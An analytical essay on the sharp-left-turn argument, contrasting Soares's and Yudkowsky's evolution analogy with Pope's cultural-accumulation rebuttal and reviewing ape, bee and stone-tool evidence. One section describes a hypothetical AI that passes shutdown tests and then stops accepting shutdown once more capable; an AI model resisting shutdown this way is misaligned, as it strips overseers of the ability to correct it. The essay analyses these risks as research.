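# Cultural accumulation, humanity's break from evolutionary fitness, and whether machine learning repeats it

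## Natural selection, machine learning and the sharp left turn

In AI safety, a sharp left turn is a scenario in which an AI system's capabilities spread quickly to many new domains but its alignment does not. Alignment here means that the system does what its developers intend, including in situations they never tested. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2022 that advanced AI will probably undergo such a turn. His central analogy is human evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to pass on their genes, and humans went on to build rockets and contraceptives. How well the analogy applies to AI depends on how similar natural selection is to training a model.

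### Selection and fitness

Natural selection requires only that organisms differ from one another, that some of the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and that offspring resemble their parents. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on whether AI systems will come under selection, credits these conditions to the biologist Richard Lewontin. When the conditions hold, heritable traits that lead to more offspring become more common without anyone planning it.

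Genetic fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes. Biologists often prefer a wider measure, inclusive fitness, which also counts the organism's effect on its relatives' reproduction, because relatives share many of its genes. An aunt with no children can still increase her inclusive fitness by helping her nieces survive and reproduce. Selection responds to fitness relative to others, so if every family doubles in size, no gene makes up a larger share of the population's genes than before.

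Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, simulated a toy population of organisms. At each step, an organism's chance of being alive is multiplied by 1 − α(1 − c), where c is how often it performs a task correctly and α sets how much the task matters to survival. If α is 0.1, an organism that is right 98% of the time runs a 0.2% risk of dying at each step, and one that is right half the time runs a 5% risk. Over several dozen generations, organisms born with the skill completely replaced those that had to learn it from nothing. Forty human generations, at 25 years each, would take a thousand years, but the simulated task was reading handwritten digits, so the speed is only an illustration.

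The genome that parents pass on is too small to contain a finished mind. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, puts the capacity of the human genome at about one gigabyte. A full list of the brain's connections would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, several hundred thousand times as much. The genes instead contain rules for growing a brain with drives such as hunger and an aversion to pain, and the brain learns much of the rest.

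### How training works

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a long calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. Developers run the model on text and measure its error with a loss function, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 1.39 if that probability was one quarter and 0.69 if it was one half.

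Gradient descent is the method for bringing the loss down. For each weight w, the training program calculates how the loss L would change if w were slightly larger, and then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w(new) = w − η · ∂L/∂w

The number η sets the size of the step. Each such change to the weights is called a weight update, and training consists of a very large number of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Soares compared natural selection with gradient descent in an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They estimate that selection on early humans could pick up only a handful of bits of information per generation. Gradient descent computes an adjustment for each of billions or trillions of weights at each batch of text. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) do not find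 this difference reassuring. They suspect that humans ended up with honesty and friendship partly because the genome has little room to store patterns, and these were simple ways of seeming honest and friendly. They also suspect that a process with more room could find other solutions.

Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it written by people. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model makes complete attempts at tasks, known as rollouts. A program or a person scores each attempt, and weight updates make the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, thinks that OpenAI trained o1, an early "reasoning" model, on problems with known answers so that the scoring could be exact. The developers then had to hope that the skill would carry over to problems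 without known answers. In science and mathematics it did, to some extent. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report of that year finds that developers increasingly rely on work done after pretraining to improve capabilities.

A model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, so every conversation starts from the same state. Yudkowsky and Soares liken the models of 2024 to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but forget what someone told them yesterday.

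### Outer and inner loops

Zador describes animals as the product of two nested processes. An outer loop, evolution, runs over generations, and an inner loop, learning, runs within a single life. When a rat pup first explores outside the nest, for example, its brain forms a map out of place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Evolution gave the pup the innate capacity to make such maps, but it has to learn which cell goes with which spot in every new environment.

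For a language model, the outer loop is the series of weight updates and the inner loop is whatever the model learns while it handles a task. If someone types in a dozen sentences of an invented language with their English meanings and asks for a translation of one more, a capable model can pick up the pattern and use it without any change to its weights. *Fast learning without synaptic plasticity in spiking neural networks* describes networks deliberately trained to learn this way. An outer loop tunes a network across a wide range of tasks. Its parameters then stay fixed, and it learns each new task only through changes in its ongoing activity.

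Comparing weight updates to evolution is convenient but optional. Zador observes that training an artificial network combines the roles of evolution and lifetime learning, and that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning". Weight updates could therefore be compared instead to learning in a child's brain between birth and adulthood, and much of the disagreement over Soares's argument stems from which comparison people prefer.

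I don't think mathematics can settle the choice.

*Direct From Darwin* (2026) cites Frank's general law, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. The change in a set of quantities θ, such as gene frequencies or model weights, equals a force f towards improvement, rescaled by a metric M, plus a bias b and noise ξ. Natural selection and gradient descent both fit the formula, but so do Newton's method and Bayesian updating. A shared formula is therefore a weak reason to expect that two processes will produce minds with the same faults.

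### The argument of 2022

Yudkowsky published the earlier form of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be lethal. Soares (2022) developed one line of reasoning from that list into a separate argument in *A central AI alignment problem*.

The argument starts from how beliefs improve. An engineer who wrongly believes that a bridge will hold learns of the mistake when it falls. In Yudkowsky's phrase, "reality hits back" at wrong predictions. In training, a wrong prediction raises the loss, which the next update reduces. Methods for getting at the truth also apply across fields, since the habits of thought that work in physics mostly work in biology too. Soares pictures good capabilities as a well that a system can slide into from many directions, because many kinds of training lead to the same accurate and useful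 ways of thinking. He therefore expects that some AI will eventually master fields such as bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

Goals get no comparable correction. An agent with the wrong goal can still have perfectly accurate beliefs, so the goal won't make its predictions fail. Training penalises bad behaviour, but only in the cases that come up during training, and two systems with different goals can behave identically in all of those cases and differently afterwards. Soares calls the goal a free parameter of the capabilities well.

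Soares illustrates this with an invented company, OpenMind, which trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and to answer moral questions correctly. The AI passes all its tests. Then it becomes far more capable, and its trained acceptance of shutdown conflicts with its goals, because nearly any goal is easier to achieve for a system that is still running. Soares expects it to stop accepting shutdown. He thinks that greater capability actively weakens the trained restraints, which is a stronger claim than that alignment fails to keep pace.

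Yudkowsky uses human evolution as evidence that an outer loop can end up with this result. Apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good, and they cannot work out how this serves their genes. Humans can work it out, but they still don't eat or mate for that reason. They use condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with a calculation of fitness. Yudkowsky concludes that, in general, training hard on an exact and simple measure does not make that measure the learner's goal.

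In *A lot of people want kids*, a later supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that many people do want children. They point out that sperm banks pay their donors, whereas people intent on spreading their genes would pay the banks. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery and makes the child immune to disease. They expect that most parents would eventually accept it, which would mean that the parents cared about their child and hardly at all about its DNA. The sperm banks are better evidence than the imagined treatment because they show how people already behave.

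All of this rests on a single case, which Soares calls the only real example of intelligence being developed that anyone can examine. That is a fair reason to take it seriously, but one example cannot show which of its features produced the outcome. Soares also admits that, inconveniently, good answers to moral questions from today's models do not count against his position, because he predicts good answers before the turn as well. He writes that he might change his mind if there were a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if AI passed some threshold of capability without any turn.

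### The difference from a fast takeoff

A fast takeoff, a very rapid rise in AI capability, is easy to confuse with a sharp left turn. The AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* defines the term so that alignment properties which held at earlier stages must fail in the new domains. If capabilities rose very rapidly and alignment kept up, there would be a fast takeoff but no sharp left turn.

Soares also distinguishes his scenario from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself, then uses its improved abilities to do so again. He says this is one route to a left turn, but humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own minds. Not everyone who worries about the turn expects it to be sudden. Byrnes would bet on a more gradual transition, perhaps over a couple of years rather than within a single training run, though he expects people to squander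 the time. Speed matters here mainly because developers need time to notice and correct problems.

### Two events in the human case

The analogy links a rise in human capability to a divergence between human behaviour and genetic fitness. Soares illustrates the rise with airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, in all of which humans with machines far outperform other animals. Contraception is the standard example of the divergence.

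A species could become cleverer and still serve its fitness, for example by inventing rockets and using them to scatter as many descendants as possible. An animal can also drift away from fitness without becoming any cleverer, as when the climate cools or a new species arrives and the animal's old habits no longer help it survive and reproduce. Byrnes thinks outside changes like these are the usual cause when animals behave in ways that do not serve their fitness. Humans are unusual in having changed their own surroundings so much and so fast.

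In Yudkowsky's chronology of the human case, the rise in capabilities began long before the break with fitness, whereas Soares expects an AI's alignment to fail "in the same stroke" as its capabilities leap forward. Yudkowsky places farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year ascent and says the break came later still, in a burst of technology that included contraception, when culture was also shaping people much more than before. For most of the ascent, then, humans were pulling away from other animals while still behaving roughly as selection would favour. Yudkowsky reads the delay as a warning, because the trouble appeared only shortly before humans became powerful enough to be dangerous to the process that had made them.

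None of this required people's drives to change. People still like sugar and sex, as their ancestors did, but the range of ways to get them has changed. Whether this is a real break with fitness is disputed.

The implications for AI depend heavily on what caused the rise in human capability. Soares says one reply he has heard is that human power came from "simply the invention of culture", but he declines to argue the point. Pope's reply, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), centres on culture.

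## The argument from cultural accumulation

Pope, an AI researcher, begins his April 2023 essay by comparing a generation of animals with a generation of humans. Animals learn throughout their lives and get better at finding food and avoiding danger, but what they learned is lost when they die. The next generation starts again with only a slightly different mix of genes.

A human generation goes through the same stages, but before people die, they also use speech, demonstration and, much later in history, writing to pass on some of what they have learned. Their children don't have to work out for themselves which berries are poisonous. Pope compares this to knowledge distillation, a technique in which one model learns from the outputs of another.

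He does not number his steps, but they come to six premises and a conclusion:

1. A brain learns far faster within a lifetime than natural selection changes a species.
2. In other animals, death wipes out this learning, so only genetic change carries over to the next generation.
3. Culture let humans pass on part of their learning, which then began to accumulate.
4. Accumulation caused the abrupt human rise in capability, without any abrupt improvement in the brain.
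5. Humans diverged from genetic fitness because each brain learns afresh, from rewards that do not track fitness directly and from surroundings unlike those of its ancestors.
6. AI developers do not train models by this two-level process, in which a slow outer loop repeatedly throws away the work of a fast inner one.

Conclusion: the human case is no evidence that AI will take a sharp left turn.

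The argument depends mainly on premises 4 and 6. The fourth is a claim about prehistory and the sixth is a claim about engineering, so a critic could accept either and reject the other. The conclusion also assumes that a precedent with a different cause has no bearing on AI. Pope states this assumption openly, and his critics dispute it.

The fifth premise changes the usual description of the break with fitness. Pope argues that every person is a new system, trained from birth, whereas people who use the evolution analogy tend to treat humanity as one system that evolution trained in the ancestral environment and that now operates in a modern one. On his account, a hunter-gatherer and an office worker are two training runs on different data, so their different behaviour is unsurprising. This seems right about how people learn, but it is less reassuring than he suggests. If behaviour depends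 this heavily on the details of training, developers who keep changing those details have a lot to worry about.

### The estimate

Pope supports his first premise with a calculation. He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, each a small step of learning, and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

Pope puts the figure at about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, the time natural selection takes to complete one step. He supposes that only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters the lasting stock of culture. That still leaves the equivalent of 120,000 updates, and he concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

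None of these inputs is a measurement. The calculation also treats one brain update as worth the same as one generation of selection, which is easier to see with the terms written out:

ratio = N × f × (b / s)

N is the number of brain updates in a generation, and f is the fraction of learning that enters culture. b is the useful information gained from one brain update, and s is the information gained from one generation of selection. Pope sets b equal to s, so they cancel. He considers this cautious because he thinks the brain probably gains more from each update than selection does from each generation.

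Biologists have tried to estimate s. According to *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022), Motoo Kimura argued in 1961 that selection gains at most about one bit of information per generation, where a generation is the time the population takes to double. Roughly, if the population doubles and half the animals then die, selection has picked one of two halves, which carries as much information as one yes-or-no answer. Worden's 1995 model gave the same limit for sexual and asexual species. David MacKay objected that the result came from how Worden had modelled fitness. Worden now grants that his proof was not rigorous, but calls MacKay's rival assumption "absurd".

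The dispute affects Pope's ratio a good deal. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) gives the limit as one unit of information per generation for asexual species. For sexual species, if only the fittest individuals breed, the maximum grows with √n, where n is the number of places in the genome under selection. With 10,000 such places, the maximum would be on the order of 100 units. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* also notes that populations can exceed the older limits, notably when sex recombines their genes.

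The brain's side of the ratio is even less clear. Much of what a person learns in any half-second is useless to anyone else, such as where they just put down a cup. The fraction f must also exclude whatever the culture already contained. A child who learns her parents' language and teaches it to her own children has passed on years of learning without adding to the total stock of knowledge.

The table varies Pope's assumptions, starting from his figure of 1.2 billion updates.

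| Assumptions | Speed of culture relative to selection |
|---|---|
| Pope's own | 120,000 |
| Brains learn only during 16 waking hours a day | 80,000 |
| One part in a million enters culture | 1,200 |
| Selection gains 100 times as much per step as a brain does | 1,200 |
| One part in a million enters culture, and selection gains 100 times as much per step | 12 |
| One part in a million enters culture, and selection gains 1,000 times as much per step | 1.2 |
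| Pope's own, but 1,000 people each add different knowledge | 120 million |

The advantage disappears only under pessimistic assumptions about both culture and selection. The last row increases the advantage, because Pope compares what a single brain learns with how selection affects an entire species. But people learn many of the same things, so multiplying by the population would overstate the gain.

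Taken literally, the estimate of one part in 10,000 means that a chain of single learners would need 10,000 generations, or 200,000 years, to store as much as one person learns in a lifetime. Any real society knows far more than one of its members could learn alone, so either the true fraction is higher or the number of contributors matters a great deal. The estimate is a decent reason to think that culture can outpace selection, but it is a poor guide to the size of the resulting leap, partly because a thousand times as much information need not bring a thousand times as much capability.

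### A removed bottleneck

Pope thinks that as ancestral brains grew larger and more efficient, their abilities rose smoothly, but for a long time this made little difference because each generation's learning was lost. Once culture could retain some of it, progress sped up enormously, even though the brains were much the same as before. Similarly, when a bath's tap is running with no plug in, putting in the plug raises the water level much more than opening the tap a little further.

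A small model shows how sharp such a change can be. Suppose each generation adds an amount a of new knowledge and successfully copies a share r of the knowledge K that it inherited:

K(next) = r × K + a

If r is below 1, the stock levels off at a / (1 − r), which is 10 times what one generation adds when r is 90%, 20 times at 95% and 100 times at 99%. If nothing is lost, the stock grows without limit, an assumption implicit in Pope's estimate. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo (2020) cites experiments by Lewis and Laland to make a similar point. Raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90% to 95% doubles the number of times people can expect to pass it on before someone gets it wrong.

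Pope concludes that the human leap gives no reason to expect a sudden jump from making an AI model bigger, since that increases how much is learned, not how much is passed on. A jump like the human one needs an overhang, a large unused resource that becomes available once a single obstacle is removed. For humans, that resource was the lifetime of learning that had always been lost at death. Pope finds it implausible that AI research contains a similar hidden gain of about a billionfold. He adds that human skills became so broad because people kept extending what there was to learn from, a process he identifies with science. He therefore sees no reason in the human record to expect an AI to become suddenly more general without a matching extension of its training data.

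The model also exposes a difficulty for Pope. The copying rate r depends on memory, imitation and language, which all depend on the brain. A modest improvement in any of these abilities could push r from 90% to 99% and multiply the stock of knowledge tenfold. Someone who says "culture removed a bottleneck" and someone who says "a small change to the brain had huge effects" might therefore be describing the same event. They would still disagree about AI, because Pope expects such an effect only where a system discards most of what it learns.

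### Three conditions, and a fourth

What would it take to repeat the human leap by the same mechanism? Pope lists three things that an AI developer would have to do:

1. Deliberately create an obvious inner optimiser whose own objective leaves out human values and aims.
2. Give this inner optimiser about a billion times more optimisation power than the outer one.
3. Let it run without supervision, limits or intervention from the outer optimiser.

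Each item comes from the human case. The inner optimiser is the brain, whose objective combines predicting what it will sense with pursuing rewards such as food and comfort, and does not include genetic fitness. The factor of a billion comes from Pope's count of updates per generation. Supervision is missing because natural selection does not intervene when a young man takes up a hobby that will leave him with fewer children. Pope suggests that anyone who fears they have built such a system by accident should look for a component that updates its parameters about a billion times as often as the explicit outer optimiser.

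But the list is incomplete, because long-lived animals largely meet all three conditions. A chimpanzee learns from hunger and pain, its brain makes an enormous number of updates before selection takes one step, and selection does nothing to correct it while it learns. Chimpanzees still lack advanced technology because, by Pope's own argument, most of what they learn is lost when they die. The list therefore needs a fourth condition, that learning persists across generations, which separates humans from other animals in his account.

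The writer Zvi Mowshowitz attacked the three conditions in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), after the essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He asks why it should matter whether anyone creates the inner optimiser deliberately, since the consequences are the same either way. He thinks GPT-4 may already simulate optimisers internally to predict people who pursue goals. He calls the factor of a billion arbitrary, because an inner process might only need to be better than the outer one at the relevant tasks. In his view, supervision only has to be too weak to keep the inner process in check, not completely absent.

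Pope replied in a comment that Mowshowitz had misread the purpose of the list, which covers only a sharp left turn that happens in the same way as the human one. He said AI systems might become misaligned for many other reasons, some of which might even cause a sharp left turn. He also explained that by "inner optimiser" he meant the brain's basic learning process, whose nearest counterpart in AI is the ordinary training process, not the goal-seeking characters simulated inside GPT-4.

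Mowshowitz accepted that he had not fully grasped this distinction but still could not see why the parallel needs a factor of a billion. He also pointed out that nothing in evolution was deliberate, so requiring deliberateness makes the AI case less like the human one.

Pope is right about the scope of his list, but its narrowness limits how reassuring it is, as Mowshowitz argues. An inner loop with a thousandfold advantage would not repeat human history in full, but it might produce a smaller version of it. The word "deliberately" can be dropped, because it describes how a developer might come to make the mistake and is not part of the mechanism. The third condition also overstates the human case. Mowshowitz observes that selection does limit culture to some extent, because celibate monastic movements could never grow very large. He thinks this worked better when culture changed slowly,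 which suggests that the speed of correction is what matters.

### The feedback gap

A feedback gap is how much an inner loop can change behaviour before the outer loop can correct it. If behaviour changes at rate v and correction takes time t to arrive, the gap is at most about v × t. Doubling the rate of change therefore raises this limit as much as doubling the delay.

Pope's three conditions, loosened in the light of Mowshowitz's objections, become the first three of four tests. Persistence is the fourth.

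| Test | What to ask | Most animals | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Does the inner loop learn from a signal that omits the outer loop's aim? | Yes | Yes |
| Power | How much does the inner loop learn between outer corrections? | A great deal | About 1.2 billion updates, on Pope's estimate |
| Supervision | How soon can the outer loop detect and correct unwanted learning? | Over generations | Over generations |
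| Persistence | Does the learning outlast the learner and reach its successors? | Very little | Much of it |

("Aim" is shorthand in the case of natural selection, which has no intentions. It means whatever the outer loop favours, in this case genetic fitness.)

Of the tests, power sets the rate v and supervision sets the delay t. The objective determines whether the change is likely to go against what the outer loop favours. An inner loop with the right objective could change behaviour a great deal without doing harm. Persistence lets each learner start from where the last one stopped. Without it, each death resets the learned behaviour, so the gap can never exceed one lifetime's worth of change.

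An ordinary workplace can have a feedback gap too. Suppose a company wants honest sales but pays its staff by the number of contracts they sign. A new salesman tries different pitches every day, his manager reviews his work once a year, and he leaves his replacement notes on what worked. After a few replacements, the company may have an effective and fairly dishonest sales technique. It could shrink the gap by reviewing work weekly, paying staff for satisfied customers, or throwing away the notes. Each test is therefore a matter of degree, and a low score on one can partly make up for a high score on another.

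### Earlier versions

Before Pope, the economist Robin Hanson used culture to explain the human leap in a debate with Yudkowsky about whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) wrote that the key human advantage was the accumulation of insights through culture. Chimpanzees have some culture, he said, but too little. Humans had language, which made culture more precise and portable, and their free hands and wider ranges gave them more use for it. Hanson also proposed that culture brings only minor benefits until its support passes a threshold. If so, a large difference in brain architecture isn't needed to explain why humans came to dominate.

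Hanson repeated the claim in his book *The Age of Em*. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains could change his view. Hanson was mainly concerned with how quickly a single AI could gain power. Pope used a similar account of human history to argue against the claim that alignment will fail when capabilities rise.

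Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered a different explanation in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that for most of the history of apes, selection did not favour the ability to make technology, do science or accumulate culture, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could go unused for a very long time. Selection responds to present advantages, and an individual gains little from passing knowledge on even when the group gains a lot. When conditions changed and selection began to favour these abilities, progress could be very fast. AI developers, in contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so Christiano expected usefulness to improve more smoothly.

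Christiano and Pope both give a reason why the human leap might not recur in AI. Christiano attributes the leap to selection starting to reward something new, while Pope attributes it to a vast amount of existing learning no longer being wasted. Christiano's account leaves room for fairly rapid changes in the brain itself, which Pope's does not require.

Ngo, an AI safety researcher, called Christiano's version the "changing selection pressures" argument and found it plausible but far from convincing. He saw only a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He considered three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture. He gave 45% to the one that best fits Christiano's argument, that selection did not directly favour cultural skills in them, partly because language is useless to an individual with nobody to talk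 to. He gave 40% to the idea that such skills are not much use without better general and social abilities, and 15% to the idea that they are too complex for animals without those abilities. Either of the last two explanations would make fast progress in AI more likely, because adding one ability could suddenly make another worthwhile or achievable. He called all these figures very rough.

Ngo was more doubtful that AI developers would avoid an oversight like evolution's, and gave a 30% chance that they would continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement. He suspected that nobody would have predicted huge gains from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example of it. He recalled that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert criticised an early type. If new ideas work by making better use of computing power, an idea that arrives late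 could produce a bigger jump, because more computing power would be available by then.

Ngo's point is also a problem for Pope, although Ngo was writing three years earlier. Pope can reply that nobody knows of a billionfold overhang in AI research. But an observer of early apes might have said the same about them, because wasted learning is hard to recognise as a resource until something starts to save it. Ngo's point doesn't show that AI research has a hidden overhang, but it does mean that the apparent absence of one is weaker evidence against it than it seems.

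In a written exchange with Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objected that chimpanzees cannot build nuclear plants because their minds are not general enough, whereas human brains were general enough even though they evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans. Evolution adds only a modest number of genes at a time, so Yudkowsky infers that a small change to a mind like a chimpanzee's can open up many domains at once, and that AI developers might come across a similar change.

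He also accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance, saying that Christiano noted that evolution differs from AI development and then defaulted to expecting smooth progress. This charge applies less to Pope, who names a specific mechanism and explains why it would produce a jump. But Yudkowsky's account competes with Pope's fourth premise. If human brains became far more general than those of other apes, culture may have been mostly a product of that change. Pope's explanation looks much stronger if a human raised without culture would be little more capable than a chimpanzee.

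## Did accumulated culture cause the human rise in capability?

It would be unethical to raise children without culture to see how capable they become, so anthropologists and psychologists instead compare toddlers with apes, study what animals learn from one another, and date early human tools. Their findings bear mostly on Pope's fourth premise, that accumulated culture produced the human rise in capability without any abrupt improvement in the brain.

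### Social learning, culture and cumulative culture

In 1953 a young Japanese macaque called Imo began washing the sand off sweet potatoes in a stream, and other macaques later began doing the same. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) reports that within a decade they were washing the potatoes in the sea between bites, possibly for the taste. By the 1980s some were digging pools in secluded places where scroungers would not see them.

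Social learning is learning from another animal or from what another animal has left behind, as when a macaque picks up washing from Imo. Culture is behaviour that individuals learn socially and that lasts in a group. In cumulative culture, later changes also build on earlier ones, making the behaviour more effective or more complex. *Chimpanzees' behavioral flexibility, social tolerance, and use of tool-composites* distinguishes this from mere change, such as one song replacing another, and from a growing list of unrelated habits. Researchers often compare cumulative culture to a ratchet, which turns forwards and does not slip back.

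Many researchers add that cumulative culture must produce something nobody could invent alone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the smartphone as an example. Potato washing probably fails this test, since one bright macaque could presumably think of any of the variations. The encyclopedia attributes part of the debate over animals to the lack of a consistent definition. Researchers can therefore agree on the facts about macaques and still disagree about whether macaques have cumulative culture.

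### Toddlers, apes and a puzzle box

In the 2000s, Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans (numbers reported by the anthropologist Eli Elster in The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*). Some tests were about the physical world and others about the social one. The children were about two and a half years old, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, and the chimpanzees were ten on average. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tests and better than both ape species on the social ones.

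This seems to support Pope. If toddlers are no better than chimpanzees at tasks with objects, much of the adult advantage must arrive later, and culture is an obvious source. But brain growth could also contribute, because a toddler's brain still has a lot of growing to do, whereas a ten-year-old chimpanzee is much closer to adulthood. The toddlers' stronger social skills may also be partly innate, in which case a change in the brain helped make human culture possible.

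The tests may also be too coarse to detect important differences. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised that the monkeys scored much like the apes. Either apes are hardly better than monkeys at such problems, or the tests fail to measure some of apes' abilities, in which case they might fail to measure some of toddlers' abilities too.

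Dean and colleagues gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box whose more advanced solutions took several steps. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports that these solutions spread among the children but not among the other primates. The children often taught, imitated and shared with one another, and the researchers saw none of this in the chimpanzees or capuchins. Dean and colleagues concluded that these social abilities together had made cumulative culture possible. However, the children had grown up among people who teach and share, so they may have acquired some of these abilities from their culture.

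### Copying what no individual could invent

Some researchers think apes never copy know-how. On this view, a chimpanzee that sees another cracking nuts learns only that nuts and stones are worth attention, and then works out the method for itself. If so, a chimpanzee tradition could never go beyond what a single chimpanzee can invent.

Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues tested this view at a sanctuary in Zambia in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024). They gave two groups, 66 chimpanzees in all, a box that dispensed peanuts. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring while inserting the ball, and push the drawer back. The box stood in each enclosure for three months with about 75 balls around it, and no chimpanzee got it to dispense peanuts, although each group once broke off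 the lid and ate the peanuts inside.

The researchers then trained one female from each group for eight days and let her use the box in front of the others during 39 two-hour sessions. Fourteen other chimpanzees learned to use it. One chimpanzee, Rachel, first succeeded after seeing it done nine times and went on to do it 926 times, while another, Renate, saw it done 406 times and never succeeded. A statistical model that compared the order of learning with who had watched whom gave little support to the idea that the fourteen had each worked it out alone. The evidence for the first three months is incomplete because recordings of hundreds of failed attempts were lost in a theft at the researchers' university.

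Bridges and colleagues found a similar result with bumblebees. To reach a drop of sugar solution, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red tab to turn a lid. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and the third for 24, and no bee opened one. During training, bees would not touch the blue tab until the researchers put a reward under it, which they later removed. The researchers then paired trained bees with 15 untrained ones for 30 to 40 short sessions, and five of the 15 learned to open the box without receiving a reward for the first step.

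In both experiments, however, the animals passed on a difficult skill that people had invented and introduced to the group. In terms of the earlier model of cultural growth, their copying rate r was above zero, but the new knowledge they added, a, was zero. Van Leeuwen and colleagues themselves doubt that social transmission is the bottleneck for cumulative culture in animals. Their doubt counts against Pope's view that better transmission caused the human leap, though one skill that spread for two months among a minority of chimpanzees is very different from a tradition that lasts for centuries.

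### Accumulation that does not stop

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that neither cumulative change nor accurate copying is likely to explain why humans became so dominant, because both also occur outside human culture. They compare human culture with animal cultures and with two other kinds of inheritance, epigenetic inheritance and parental effects. In epigenetic inheritance, parents pass on changes in gene activity without changes to the DNA sequence. Parental effects include the conditions a mother provides for her young.

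Researchers have claimed some form of cumulative culture for crows, baboons, pigeons, chimpanzees, macaques, bighorn sheep and moose, according to *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture*. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) adds humpback whales, whose songs spread between groups and grow more complex over time. In an experiment with homing pigeons, researchers kept replacing one member of a pair with a newcomer, and these pairs found efficient routes home faster than fixed pairs or single birds. But a single pigeon could in principle find the same route, and routes can't improve beyond a straight line.

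Other researchers see less evidence that animal culture accumulates. *The transition from animal to human culture* says that animal traditions are old and widespread but in general neither improve nor become more complex. The primatologist Christophe Boesch argued that several chimpanzee techniques, such as nut-cracking and digging for honey, probably developed in stages. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* points out that this argument is weak because nobody saw the stages happen, and Boesch inferred them from differences between groups.

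Morgan and Feldman's own answer is that human culture is open-ended, meaning that the range of things it can produce keeps growing. Elster illustrates this with chimpanzees that crack nuts with stones. By watching one another, they might learn to pick better stones, but eventually they would reach the limit of what a handheld stone can do. Tying the stone to a stick would get them past that limit. Someone who understands why the stick helps can also put handles on blades and brushes, so one discovery makes many others possible. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, similarly distinguishes making better use of a known physical effect from finding a new one, and attributes the open-endedness of human culture to the discovery of new effects.

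Pope's model of the human rise needs only retention. But on Morgan and Feldman's account, animals can retain what they learn and add to it, and then they get stuck, so an account of the human rise has to explain why humans did not. The *Open Encyclopedia* mentions the possibility that getting unstuck depends on abilities such as setting new goals, recombining parts and reasoning by analogy. These are abilities of individual minds, so a change in the brain may have been essential after all.

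### When accumulation began

The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. Oldowan tools, mostly sharp flakes struck from a larger stone, appear about 2.9 million years ago, and Acheulean hand-axes about 1.75 million years ago. Paige and Perreault studied the complexity of stone tools over this whole period. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reports their finding that hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line) depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago.

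Archaeologists can estimate a technique's complexity from the steps it requires. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* finds four nested levels of action in striking an Oldowan flake and six in the late Acheulean method, because the later toolmaker first has to prepare the surface the hammerstone will hit. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* puts the earliest evidence of cumulative culture between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. Part of that evidence is tools with several components, such as stone-tipped spears, which are very hard to learn to make just by watching.

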